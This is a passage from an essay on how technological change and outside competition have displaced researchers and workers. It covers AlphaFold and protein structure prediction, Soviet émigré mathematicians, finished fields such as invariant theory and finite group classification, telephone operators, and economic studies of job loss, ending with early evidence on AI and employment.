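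Two years later he wrote that the core field had been "blown to pieces". He had worked for more than a decade on predicting a structure from a single sequence, and his group had spent two years on a technique similar to one that appeared in AlphaFold 2. He compared the remaining work to finding a second proof of a theorem, which may be interesting but earns less credit than the first. Method builders had to change direction at once, while experimenters could keep doing the same work for several years.

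He advised young researchers to consider what DeepMind would want to work on next. DeepMind preferred problems with plenty of data and a clear measure of success, so researchers would be safer where data were scarce or where the hard part was deciding what to ask. He expected protein complexes to be the most competitive area. The process by which a protein folds, as opposed to its final shape, seemed to him safe for at least five years. He told people who enjoyed puzzles for their own sake to carry on, and people who wanted to be useful to look for neglected questions.

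The only systematic evidence on how laboratories responded concerns the first AlphaFold. Cavalli, in *Responding to Advances in AI*, studied academic groups that took part in CASP. Groups led by generalists tended to shrink and broaden their mix of expertise, while specialists expanded their groups and hired more computer scientists. So many laboratories first responded by investing more in prediction, but this was before AlphaFold 2 made the original problem much less worth working on. No one seems to have traced what individual developers of prediction methods did after 2020.

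More is known about what happened to the people who built AlphaFold. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reported in August 2026 that DeepMind had dissolved the team, and that many members had moved more than a year earlier. Some went to other Google projects or to Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that DeepMind launched. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2, left for the AI company Anthropic. Debora Marks, a biologist whose group had pioneered some of the methods behind AlphaFold, approved of the decision and asked, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" But a Nobel laureate has better career options than a graduate student whose thesis topic has just become obsolete.

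### The next problems and the money for them

DeepMind took on some of the problems that method builders could move to. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins interact with one another and with DNA, RNA and possible drugs. Independent groups have since built their own versions, so AlphaFold 3 has also given academics something to work on.

Even with AlphaFold, researchers still struggle to predict how proteins change shape as they work and how other molecules bind to them, CASP co-founder John Moult told Scientific American. CASP has shifted toward such problems. The Protein Structure Prediction Center, which runs the contest, lists targets for its 17th round that include complexes, RNA, molecules that bind to proteins, and sets of alternative shapes. People who build prediction methods therefore still had problems to work on six years after AlphaFold 2, though they faced stronger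 competition than before.

The contest's funding is less secure. A grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had supported it since 2012 and paid $638,990 in 2023, according to NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*. The grant period ended on May 31, 2025. The 17th round opened its first target that November, and its website still names an NIH institute as its sponsor, though that may be left over from the old grant. The end of one grant does not show that funders lost interest because of AlphaFold.

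Other contests now compete for people with these skills. The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* describes prizes for work on longevity, Alzheimer's disease and computer models of cells.

### Why there was still work to do

Experimenters were still needed partly because predicted structures can be wrong. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted and experimental structures, in which around 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were in meaningfully different positions. Finding such errors requires an experiment, whereas a proof can be confirmed without one.

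AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, but biologists may need to know its shape when it is attached to a particular drug or in acidic conditions. Experimenters can create those conditions and observe the shape. The results can help train later programs, which is especially useful for complexes, because the archive contains far fewer of them.

Most biologists also wanted structures so they could answer other questions. Andrea Pauli's laboratory, for example, knew that Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilization, but not how it recognized sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of a little-known protein, Tmem81. The prediction led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins together recognize Bouncer, and they confirmed this with further experiments.

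To find out how common this was, Hill and Stein compared proteins that already had an experimental structure in 2021 with proteins that got their first structure from AlphaFold. Research on the second group, not counting papers that reported structures, rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the first. Some other change around 2021 might have contributed, but papers on the second group were about 50 percent more likely to cite AlphaFold than papers on the first.

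They found no similar increase in early drug research on these proteins, although the estimate is imprecise. A company looking for a drug needs evidence of what a protein does in a disease as well as the protein's structure, and biologists still have to gather that evidence from experiments on cells and animals.

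## Mathematicians displaced before AI: Soviet emigrants and finished fields

Mathematicians were losing work to others long before AI could prove theorems. The best-measured case began around 1990, as the Soviet Union collapsed and many of its mathematicians moved abroad. In other cases, somebody solved a field's central problem, and its specialists had to find something else to do.

### Why the Soviet influx was a natural experiment

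Mathematics in the Soviet Union developed apart from the West for most of the country's existence. In 1936 the authorities accused Nikolai Luzin, a prominent Moscow mathematician, of saving his main results for foreign journals. Stalin spared his life, but Soviet mathematicians then began to publish almost entirely in Soviet journals and in Russian. They needed special permission to publish abroad, and officials opened the letters they received from other countries.

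As a result, Soviet and American mathematicians specialized in different fields. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school at Moscow State University that drew gifted students into areas such as probability and mechanics. Few Soviet mathematicians chose statistics, which was politically dangerous because it involved sensitive data. In the late 1980s Americans published about three times as many papers as the Soviets overall. But the Soviets published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, and only 0.06 papers in statistics for every American one.

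The economists Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, treated the Soviet collapse as a natural experiment, an event that affects some people but not others like them, much as a planned experiment would. Hardly anyone had expected the collapse, so American mathematicians had not chosen their fields with Soviet competition in mind. After it, specialists in differential equations had many new rivals, while statisticians had few.

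The newcomers were few but very productive. Of about 12,200 active Soviet mathematicians, 1,051 emigrated, 336 of them to the United States, which had about 29,400 active mathematicians of its own. Between 1992 and 2008, the average émigré in America published 27 papers, compared with just under 7 for the average American. The émigrés' share of American papers rose from almost nothing to about 12 percent in the ten most Soviet fields, but stayed below 4 percent in the ten most American fields.

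### How they measured overlap

Borjas and Doran sorted each American's papers from 1960 to 1989 into 63 fields and compared the mix with the Soviet one. One of their three measures, the index of similarity, is

*D* = 1 − ½ Σ |*a* − *s*|,

where *a* is the share of the American's papers in a field, *s* is the share of Soviet papers in the same field, and the sum runs over all the fields. Suppose there were only three fields, and the Soviets had 50 percent of their papers in the first, 30 in the second and 20 in the third. An American with 20, 30 and 50 percent differs from them by 30, 0 and 30 points. Half the total is 30 points, so the index is 0.7. It is 1 for an identical mix and 0 if the two have no field in common.

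A second measure is the correlation between the two sets of shares. It was about −0.04 for Frank Harary, who published 416 papers in the period, more than any other American, and 0.63 for Avner Friedman, who published 290. The third measure gives more weight to the fields where the Soviets published most.

They then tested whether output fell more for mathematicians with more overlap by comparing each person's output before and after 1992, allowing for career stage and for changes that affected everyone in a given year.

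### What happened to the Americans who overlapped

American mathematicians published less the more closely their work matched the Soviet mix. Going from no correlation to a perfect one cut output by 0.13 papers a year, or about 2.2 papers from 1992 to 2008, a third of what the average American mathematician published in those years. But nobody's work matched the Soviet mix perfectly. At Friedman's level of correlation, the predicted loss is about 1.4 papers, and among Americans who supervised doctoral students, the average correlation was only 0.09.

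To get a better idea of the size of the effect, Borjas and Doran did a second calculation. They used the same Americans' careers up to 1991 to predict how many papers they would publish in each later year, then compared the predictions with the actual numbers. They grouped the mathematicians by the index of similarity.

| Group | Predicted papers a year, 1992–1999 | Actual papers a year |
|---|---|---|
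| Quarter with the most overlap | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Quarter with the least overlap | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés in America | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 |

The most exposed quarter published about a fifth less than predicted, while the least exposed published far more, so the predictions were not very accurate for everyone. Total output, including the émigrés' work, was close to what American mathematicians would probably have produced without them. A similar calculation that ran to 2008 also found no clear change in the total.

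The Americans whose fields most closely matched the Soviets' also published nearly a fifth fewer papers in the top tenth by citations after 1992. The estimated fall for the top hundredth was smaller and could be due to chance.

Some people did gain from the new ideas. Persi Diaconis at Harvard told the New York Times in 1990 that he had asked a Soviet visitor about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and that together they would be able to solve it. Highly exposed Americans who wrote papers with an émigré had neither a drop nor an increase in highly cited papers, but only about 6 percent of the highly exposed ever wrote one with an émigré. The émigrés presumably preferred to work with people who were already doing well, so this doesn't prove that collaboration protected anyone.

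Others stopped publishing. In any given year after 1992, a mathematician with perfect overlap was about 50 percent more likely to publish a last paper than one with none. Among those less than ten years into their careers, the risk tripled. Among those with at least twenty years' experience, the effect was small, and by two of the three measures it could be due to chance. Older mathematicians mostly had tenure. It's impossible to tell from the data who gave up research and who couldn't get a journal to accept their papers, or what either group earned.

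Complete overlap also made mathematicians 17 percentage points more likely to change institutions than no overlap. Young mathematicians were about 10 points more likely to move if their department later hired an émigré, but this made no difference for older ones.

Borjas and Doran report that the people who left such departments went to institutions that published 91 percent fewer papers. That figure probably exaggerates the harm because it doesn't account for the size of the departments they left. Leading departments hired many of the émigrés, and somebody who leaves one of the largest departments in the country will nearly always end up at a smaller one. Overlap had no clear effect on how far down people moved, so there is good evidence that exposed mathematicians moved more often but weaker evidence that competition pushed them down the rankings.

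The losses were about as large in 2000–2008 as in the 1990s, and by some measures larger. Borjas and Doran think academics who have spent some years away from research can rarely get back into it.

Many American mathematicians tried to protect themselves by changing fields. Borjas and Doran (2015) found in *Cognitive Mobility* that they moved away from the fields that received many émigrés, although the new theorems and new people to learn from could have attracted them instead. The exposed group's output still fell, so moving evidently did not fully offset the loss.

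### New doctorates in the 1990s

New mathematics PhDs had no post to protect. The American Mathematical Society (AMS) surveys them every year. *1996 AMS-IMS-MAA Annual Survey (First Report)* (Fulton, 1996) reports that 5.7 percent of those whose employment status was known were unemployed in the fall of 1990, and 12.4 percent a year later. The rate reached a record 14.7 percent in 1995 and then fell to 9.4 percent in 1996.

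The job fair at the American Mathematical Society's winter meeting had 418 positions in 1988, with 0.8 applicants for each. By 1995 it had 108 positions, with 7.6 applicants for each, according to *Review of AMS Employment Activities* (Notices of the AMS, 1996).

Soviet emigration was only part of the reason jobs were scarce. People from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13 percent of newly hired faculty in 1991–92, but American universities were also awarding many more doctorates in mathematics. The annual number rose from 732 in 1984–85 to 1,226 ten years later, an increase larger than the whole group of 336 émigrés. Mathematics departments also cut recruitment by 27 percent after 1990 and often did not replace people who retired. The 1996 AMS review listed other possible causes, including general economic cuts, immigration from China, and an end to the growth of science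 itself.

Many graduates left universities or took insecure jobs in them. Business and industry employed 26.8 percent of the new doctorates working in the United States in 1996, up from 22.9 percent the year before. Among 256 questionnaire respondents with academic jobs, 64 percent were in posts that could not lead to tenure, and more than half of those posts would last two years at most. In departments that awarded doctorates, the share without a route to tenure was 84 percent.

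The unemployment rate straight after graduation overstates how many people never found work. The AMS's rate for the class of 1995 had dropped to 10.7 percent by the next spring. NSF's *What's Happening in the Labor Market Conditions* (1997), which draws on a federal survey of people with doctorates, gives 4.0 percent for recent graduates in the mathematical sciences. It still calls rates of this size unusually high for such a skilled group.

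Students reacted to the bad news, and in the fall of 1996 the AMS counted 8.9 percent fewer new full-time graduate students in mathematics departments with doctoral programs than a year earlier, the fifth annual drop in a row. The AMS declined to call for smaller doctoral programs. It told departments to prepare students for jobs outside universities, and together with another society it got $345,000 from the Sloan Foundation, partly to collect profiles of people who used mathematics in other careers. It also invited more companies to its job fair, with limited success.

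The job market did recover, but too late for many people who had graduated in 1992. Between 2005 and 2008, when universities awarded 1,200 to 1,350 mathematics doctorates a year, the unemployment rate reported by the AMS was 2.4 to 4.7 percent, according to the American Institute of Mathematics' *Data on new and recent math PhDs* (2009).

### Posts, pages and the émigré chemists

Borjas and Doran argue that the influx of excellent mathematicians did not lead to more mathematics because the number of research posts hardly changed. Departments that awarded doctorates had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. In the highest-ranked departments, the number fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help bring Soviet mathematicians into American mathematics, and all 54 refused.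 If an émigré took a post, someone else went without one, and perhaps ended up with a heavy teaching load or a Wall Street job that left no time for research.

Mathematicians also compete for limited journal space and readers' limited time. Borjas and Doran compared countries to separate this competition from the competition for jobs. Britain and France received many émigrés, while Japan received seven and China none, but mathematicians in any country could face competition from Soviet authors for pages. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, exposed mathematicians lost more output where more émigrés had arrived. They also tended to lose more where mathematicians published in the same journals as foreigners.

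Ten countries are very few for this sort of analysis, and the link with émigré numbers is much weaker when all 26 countries in the data are included. The result on journals is still relevant to AI, because AI-generated theorems can compete with mathematicians' work for attention even if AI systems don't compete for professorships. Funders may then decide that they need fewer posts.

Chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States provide a test of the explanation, because the number of jobs in their field could grow. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention*, compared the émigrés' research fields with those of other German chemists. After 1933, patents by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields.

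The émigrés might have gone into fields that were about to grow in America anyway, so Moser and her colleagues repeated the analysis using the fields in which chemists dismissed by the Nazis had worked before 1933. Nobody had chosen those fields with American patents in mind. They again found a substantial increase.

Neither study found that incumbents became more productive, although the two seem to contradict each other. In chemistry, the increase came from new researchers whom the émigrés had attracted, not from Americans already working in these fields. In mathematics, incumbents' output fell and total output stayed about the same.

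Borjas and Doran's explanation fits this difference. A company that expects to sell a new dye or drug can hire another chemist, and the patent office doesn't limit the number of patents it grants. The German chemists may also have taken fewer university posts from Americans because, as *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* describes, many universities in the 1930s did not want to hire Jews. The comparison makes the fixed number of posts a plausible reason for the mathematicians' losses, but doesn't prove it, because patents and papers measure different things and the two events were sixty years apart.

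### Invariant theory after Hilbert

The Soviet émigrés took some of the work in fields that still had plenty of open problems. Specialists in invariant theory had a different difficulty in the 1890s, because a young outsider solved the main problem they had been working on.

An invariant is a quantity that stays the same when one rewrites an expression in new variables. For example, replacing *x* by *x* + *y* in *x*² + 6*xy* + 2*y*² gives *x*² + 8*xy* + 9*y*². Squaring half the middle coefficient and subtracting the product of the other two gives 9 − 2 = 7 for the first expression and 16 − 9 = 7 for the second. More complicated expressions have many invariants, and one can combine them to make more. The central question was whether a finite list of basic invariants always generates all the others.

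The German mathematician Paul Gordan proved in 1868 that it does for expressions in two variables. His proof also gave a way to calculate the list, and he and others spent the next two decades on these calculations, which could fill many pages. In 1890 David Hilbert proved that a finite list exists for any number of variables. His proof did not show how to calculate the list, and Gordan at first objected to the proof. Hilbert published a more constructive treatment in 1893 and then left the subject for number theory.

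*The Death of a Mathematical Theory* (1966), by the sociologist Charles Fisher, traces what became of the people who worked on invariant theory. Fisher argues that a theory survives as long as somebody works on it and trains successors, and that the invariant theorists trained very few. Mathematicians often say instead that Hilbert killed the theory.

The older specialists did not have to leave. Gordan's professorship did not depend on invariants being fashionable, and he continued to work on them. He later accepted Hilbert's method and simplified one of the proofs. In England Alfred Young, who became a country clergyman, went on publishing for decades. The diagrams he invented, now called Young tableaux, turned out to be very useful in other parts of algebra.

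Emmy Noether was the most important mathematician to change direction. In her 1907 dissertation under Gordan, she calculated more than 300 invariants of one type of expression. She later dismissed this work as rubbish and helped found modern abstract algebra, which owed more to Hilbert's way of thinking than to Gordan's. A student who started twenty years after her would probably never have learned Gordan's methods.

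So the field lost its future specialists more than its existing ones. It revived in the 1960s, long after Gordan's death in 1912, when David Mumford used Hilbert's ideas to build a new theory in geometry. Computers later made the old calculations practical again.

### Group theory after the classification

Specialists in finite groups solved the main problem of their own field. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups are built from simple groups, which cannot be broken down into smaller ones, roughly as whole numbers are built from primes. From the 1950s to the early 1980s, about a hundred mathematicians worked on a complete list of the finite simple groups. The list consists of several infinite families and 26 exceptions, and the proof takes up more than 10,000 journal pages.

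Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the effort, announced around 1980 that it was complete. But one part of the argument remained unfinished until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a proof of about 1,200 pages.

Some of the group theorists went on to rewrite the proof. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out to produce a shorter version in a single series of books. The first volume appeared in 1994, two years after Gorenstein's death, and the series has continued for decades. Digesting a proof on this scale required people who had mastered the original techniques. As they grew old, the remaining experts worried that nobody would understand the argument after them, since young mathematicians had little reason to spend years learning to prove something already proved.

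Others used the list, which made many old problems in algebra solvable. A mathematician who wants to show that every finite group has some property can often reduce the question to simple groups and then check them family by family. John Thompson, who had done some of the most important work toward the classification, began studying which groups can arise as the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Others studied the Monster, the largest of the 26 exceptions, which has unexpected connections with number theory and physics.

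Nobody seems to have followed the careers of all hundred or so people, as Borjas and Doran did for the Americans exposed to Soviet competition, so we can't say how many left research or how much their careers suffered. The well-known ones had tenure and plenty to do. A student who had started a thesis on the classification in 1980 was in a weaker position. That student had trained in methods whose main purpose had just been achieved, and had to find another problem before looking for a job.

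## What became of displaced workers: the measured outcomes

For most of the professions described so far, nobody tracked what people did after they left or how much they earned. Economists have tracked other displaced workers, using census, tax and social security records that often cover ten years or more.

### The switch to dial telephones

The best historical evidence is on American telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. According to the Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank, operators needed months of practice to handle several tasks at once. In the early decades of the telephone, an operator also knew her 50 to 100 customers by name, took messages, made wake-up calls and gave out sports scores.

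In 1920 about 2 percent of American women with jobs were telephone operators. Most worked for AT&T, the country's largest employer, which ran much of the telephone network. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross studied what happened to these women, and to those who would later have become operators, when dial telephones let callers connect their own calls.

Automatic telephone switching spread slowly. Mechanical switching existed by the early 1890s, but AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and did not complete the changeover until 1978, according to Conversable Economist's *Telephone Operators* (2024). Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain that AT&T had organized nearly all its other activities around the operators, so it had to change those too. Automatic switching was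 also profitable only in larger markets, because manual switching became much harder as a network grew. A hundred subscribers can make 4,950 different connections, while 10,000 can make about 50 million.

In any one city, however, the change was abrupt. The telephone company prepared for two or three years, and then engineers moved the wires from the switchboard to the new equipment in a few minutes. Similar cities often switched at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. These differences let Feigenbaum and Gross separate the effect of automation from national trends.

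Operators still handled long-distance calls, information and emergencies. These tasks were harder, and companies preferred experienced women for them. The number of operators in the telephone industry rose from about 135,000 in 1920 to about 153,000 in 1940 because the network had grown, but the share who were young, white, American-born women fell from 68 percent to 28 percent.

### The young women who came later

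Feigenbaum and Gross first looked at entrants. They used censuses from 1910 to 1940 for 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had switched to dial by 1940. They used difference-in-differences to compare changes in the work of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 between cities that switched and cities that did not. They chose this group because most operators came from it. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940.

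Larger cities tended to switch first and might have been changing in other ways, so the comparison adjusts for population. Young women's employment had also followed similar trends in both kinds of city before the switch.

The number of young operators fell immediately by 50 to 80 percent, which eliminated almost 2 percent of all jobs held by young women. The loss affected more women than this because as many as 40 percent of operators left each year and the companies were always hiring. Up to 15 percent of women born around 1900 may have worked as an operator at some point.

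Even so, young women in later years were about as likely to have a job as before. Their employment rate changed by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points in either direction. That margin is slightly larger than the loss of operator jobs, so the data make a matching rise in joblessness unlikely but don't quite rule it out.

Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points. The share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists, stenographers or secretaries by 0.5. Women in their early twenties often got office jobs that paid about as well as operating a switchboard. Those under 21 were more likely to wait tables, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2 percent.

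Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for women the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, as when a doctor's office hired a stenographer to take notes on patients. They found no sign that wages fell in these occupations, although their wage data are too imprecise to rule out a fall of 10 percent.

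New jobs did not appear everywhere. Young women's employment fell after the switch in places where the Depression was most severe. Cities that depended on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, also seem to have created fewer new jobs for young women.

### The operators who already had the job

Incumbents were harder to study because most women changed their names when they married, which makes it difficult to find the same person in two censuses. Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 16,000 operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,000 from 1930 to 1940 using FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach old records to their ancestors. They compared each operator with other working women from the same neighborhood, of similar age and the same marital status, and then compared cities that had automated with cities that had not.

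Ten years later, operators from cities that had automated were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those from cities that had not. The effect looks small because most operators soon left the job anyway. Even in cities that kept manual switchboards, only about a quarter were still operators after ten years.

Women over 25 lost the most. Without the switch, around 40 percent of them would still have been operators a decade later. The switch reduced that share by 12 to 14 percentage points and the share with any job by about 7 points, so roughly half of those who lost an operator job they would otherwise have kept were not working.

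Compared with operators from cities without dial, those who did work were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and their occupations paid about 5 percent less on average. The censuses did not record wages until 1940, so these figures rely on the typical pay for each occupation. They miss anyone who stayed in a well-paid occupation but earned less than others in it.

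Few displaced operators found a related job. Hotels, hospitals and other large organizations had their own switchboards, and the number of operators outside the telephone industry rose from about 6,000 in 1920 to 41,000 in 1940. But the switch to dial barely changed a displaced operator's chance of getting one of these jobs, and it raised her chance of getting a different telephone industry job by only 1 percentage point.

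A 1933 report by the US Women's Bureau, cited by Feigenbaum and Gross, describes what happened to 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had jobs elsewhere, mostly in shops, in offices or at private switchboards. The other 27 apparently had no job. Many of the women had spent time unemployed and then earned less than before.

Entrants therefore did better than incumbents, but the study followed individual incumbents, while for entrants it measured whole age groups. Fewer than one in fifty working women in those groups would have been an operator, so if some of those few women ended up much worse off, the group's average would hardly change.

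### What a layoff costs

Modern research on job loss mostly builds on a 1993 study by the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan. They used earnings records from Pennsylvania in the 1970s and 1980s and concentrated on people who had worked for the same employer for at least six years. They compared workers who left sharply shrinking firms with similar workers who kept their jobs. The displaced workers' earnings began to fall before they left and were still far below the comparison group's years later. Losses were large even for people who found a new job at a similar firm.

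Later studies have used similar methods. *Sources of displaced workers’ long-term earnings losses* (Woodbury and colleagues, 2020) examines Americans who lost their jobs around the 2008 recession. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (Athey, Simon and colleagues, 2023) examines workers in Sweden whose workplaces closed, so employers could not simply have dismissed the weakest.

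| Study | Who lost their jobs | Loss at first | Loss later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan | Long-serving workers at shrinking firms in Pennsylvania | Larger than later | About 25 percent after several years |
| Woodbury and colleagues | Long-serving American workers, 2008–2010 | About half | 15 percent after five years |
| Athey and colleagues | Swedish workers whose workplaces closed | 24 percent | About 8 percent after ten years |

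The American figures for 2008 to 2010 come from Equitable Growth's research summary, *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* (2021). Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) report that studies since 1993 have typically found lasting losses of 15 to 25 percent, with older and less educated workers losing more.

Most people who lose a job eventually work again, so their long-term loss is mainly lower pay. Woodbury and his colleagues found that displaced workers' hourly wages fell when they changed jobs and recovered slowly, if at all. Leaving an employer that paid unusually well explained only 11 percent of the lost earnings. The rest probably came from workers' skills being less useful in the new job, or from losing a job that had suited them particularly well.

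### When a whole occupation shrinks

These studies are about people who lost a particular job, often in an occupation that still needed workers. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when demand for an occupation declines. It follows Swedish workers from 1985, when they were 25 to 36 years old, until 2013.

They identified declining occupations from an American government handbook that lists how many people work in each occupation and how many the government expects to in future. They counted an occupation as declining if its American workforce fell by more than a quarter between the mid-1980s and 2016. About 13 percent of Swedish employees in 1985 worked in these occupations, which included typists and machine fitters. By using American data, they got a finer list of occupations and avoided measuring occupational decline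 and its effects in the same labor market.

People in these occupations earned about 5 percent less over the 28 years than workers in other occupations who had been similar in age, sex, education, home region and pay. When Edin and colleagues compared only people in similar occupations and industries, the difference was about 2 percent. Workers in the affected occupations also lost between two and six months of work over the period.

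The average is small partly because many people changed occupations, including people whose occupations were doing well. Only 29 percent of the whole sample were in the same occupation in 2013 as in 1985. Workers who started in a declining occupation were about 11 percentage points less likely to stay in it than similar workers in other occupations. Occupations can also shrink without many layoffs, as people retire and employers hire fewer replacements.

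The average combines very different outcomes for workers in the same occupation. Those in the lowest-paid third of their occupation in 1985 lost 8 to 11 percent of their earnings and more than a year of employment over the following 28 years.

Edin and colleagues suggest that weaker workers lost more because changing occupation takes time and effort. Capable workers get hired elsewhere quickly, while weaker ones may be unable to leave, or may leave only after a layoff and then spend a long time unemployed. Unemployment accounted for about a third of the lost working time. The simplest economic theory, in which people can change jobs freely, would predict the opposite. If demand fell for typists but not for cashiers, the worst typists would lose little, since they could earn about as much by working as cashiers. The best typists would lose more, because few of them would be equally good at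 the new job.

The estimated losses of 2 to 5 percent are relative to workers in other occupations. New technology probably raised some of those workers' pay, which would make the true loss smaller than estimated. But displaced workers could also have moved into neighboring occupations and pushed down pay there, which would make the estimates too low. When the researchers left out groups that combined declining and stable occupations, the estimates rose slightly, to between 3 and 6 percent.

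Displacement may also have harmed workers less in Sweden than it would have elsewhere, because Sweden spends a lot on retraining and support for the unemployed. The researchers found similarly modest average losses in the United States, but those estimates were less precise.

### Why average losses are mild and some are severe

The Swedish study's loss of 2 to 5 percent and the layoff studies' loss of 25 percent can both be correct. The Swedish study averages over everyone who started in a declining occupation, whether or not they lost a job, while the layoff studies average only over people who were laid off.

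Suppose 100 people work in an occupation that slowly shrinks. Employers lay off 15 of them, who each earn 25 percent less for the rest of their careers. The other 85 stay until retirement or move to equally good jobs. The average loss across all 100 is 3.75 percent, which doesn't match any individual worker's loss.

Losses are also very uneven among laid-off workers. In *Adjusters and Casualties*, Hanushek and colleagues used German social security records to estimate what each displaced worker would have earned had they kept their job. They found that a small number of people with catastrophic losses account for most of the average loss. According to IZA World of Labor's *Job loss is not always a disaster*, the typical worker whose firm closed lost the equivalent of three months' salary over five years, or about 5 percent of earnings. Nearly a quarter earned more than they would have in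 the old job.

Workers of the same age, sex and education who lost their jobs at the same firm could have very different outcomes, so it was hard to tell in advance who would suffer. Hanushek and colleagues found that people who lost little had quickly changed industry, occupation and especially region, while people with catastrophic losses made about as many of these changes, but later. This doesn't prove that moving quickly protects people, since someone with a good offer has more reason to move. In Sweden, Athey and colleagues also found large differences among people of the same age and schooling, but the worst losses were concentrated among workers who were already vulnerable.

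Technological change is one reason a layoff can do lasting damage. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) estimate that it accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after a job loss. They measured the change in each occupation from how often online job advertisements asked for computer and software skills in 2007 and 2017. They then compared these measurements with a survey of Americans who had lost their jobs through no fault of their own.

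Pay fell most for workers from the occupations that had changed most. New jobs in their old occupation required skills they did not have, so many moved to lower-paying occupations where they could still use what they knew. The economist Sarah Bana similarly found that Americans displaced from shrinking occupations spent longer without work and earned less once they found it than people displaced from other occupations in the same state and year.

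The 45 percent applies only to people who had already lost a job. It mostly reflects workers who needed to learn new software, which is a milder change than having their main task automated.

### Do education and experience help?

Highly educated workers usually lose less after an ordinary layoff. But in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) found that a degree gave little protection against technology that directly replaced workers' tasks.

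One study compared the text of important American patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. If a patent resembled an occupation's routine tasks, the study classed the invention as labor-saving. If it resembled the other tasks, the invention was classed as labor-augmenting, meaning it should make workers more productive. The study then used social security records to follow individual Americans' earnings from 1978 to 2016, even when people changed jobs.

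Labor-saving inventions reduced the earnings of affected workers of all ages, in both offices and factories, with or without a degree. More than half of this loss came from workers becoming more likely to leave their employer and take a large pay cut at the same time.

Labor-augmenting inventions raised total pay in the affected jobs, mainly because employers hired more people. New entrants earned more, but workers already in those jobs earned somewhat less on average, with the losses concentrated among older and better-paid white-collar workers. Kogan and colleagues think these workers had earned more than their peers because they were good at older methods, which the new technology made less valuable.

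In Sweden, by contrast, the lowest-paid people in an occupation lost the most. The two results concern different situations. When an occupation shrinks, its weaker members have the most trouble finding other work, but people who excelled at the old way of working have the most to lose if the occupation instead grows around a new tool.

AI that does the hardest part of an expert's job fits neither category well, and the earnings records end in 2016. There is also little direct evidence on the earnings of people with doctorates. Borjas and Doran, for example, counted the papers of American mathematicians who faced Soviet competition but did not measure their salaries.

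### Health and satisfaction

Losing a job can also damage people's health. The economists Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter studied death rates among men in Pennsylvania who had lost long-held jobs in the 1970s and 1980s. In the year after the job loss, their death rate was 50 to 100 percent higher than otherwise expected. Twenty years later, it was still 10 to 15 percent higher. If the effect lasted for life, it would reduce the life expectancy of a man displaced at 40 by 1 to 1.5 years.

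Those men lost their income as well as their work, often in places where other jobs were scarce. The effect on someone who keeps a salary but loses the core task could be much smaller. The closest evidence comes from the New York printers with guaranteed jobs, who suffered from having nothing to do, and from British translators, who were less satisfied the more post-editing they did. The evidence on both groups lacks the kind of comparison used in the studies of earnings.

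Work also gives people friends and company. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that telephone operators had strong social ties at work and ask whether the switch to dial broke those ties, but they could not answer this with census data.

### AI and employment so far

The first large studies of AI's effect on jobs use data that end in 2024 or 2025, before AI systems could prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. There is also little older evidence to compare them with. Liu and Papanikolaou (2025) note that systematic evidence on technology's long-run effect on demand for workers remains limited.

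In August 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published an analysis of records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to the less exposed ones. The number of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them. Pay hardly changed.

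Interest rates also rose in 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The researchers allowed for anything that affected a whole company and got similar results when they left out technology companies. But a company that needs to save money for some other reason may also first stop hiring beginners, and these checks would not fully account for that.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI chatbots, including accountants, journalists and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Up to 2024, chatbots had not measurably changed pay or hours, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. The workers reported that chatbots saved them about 3 percent of their time.

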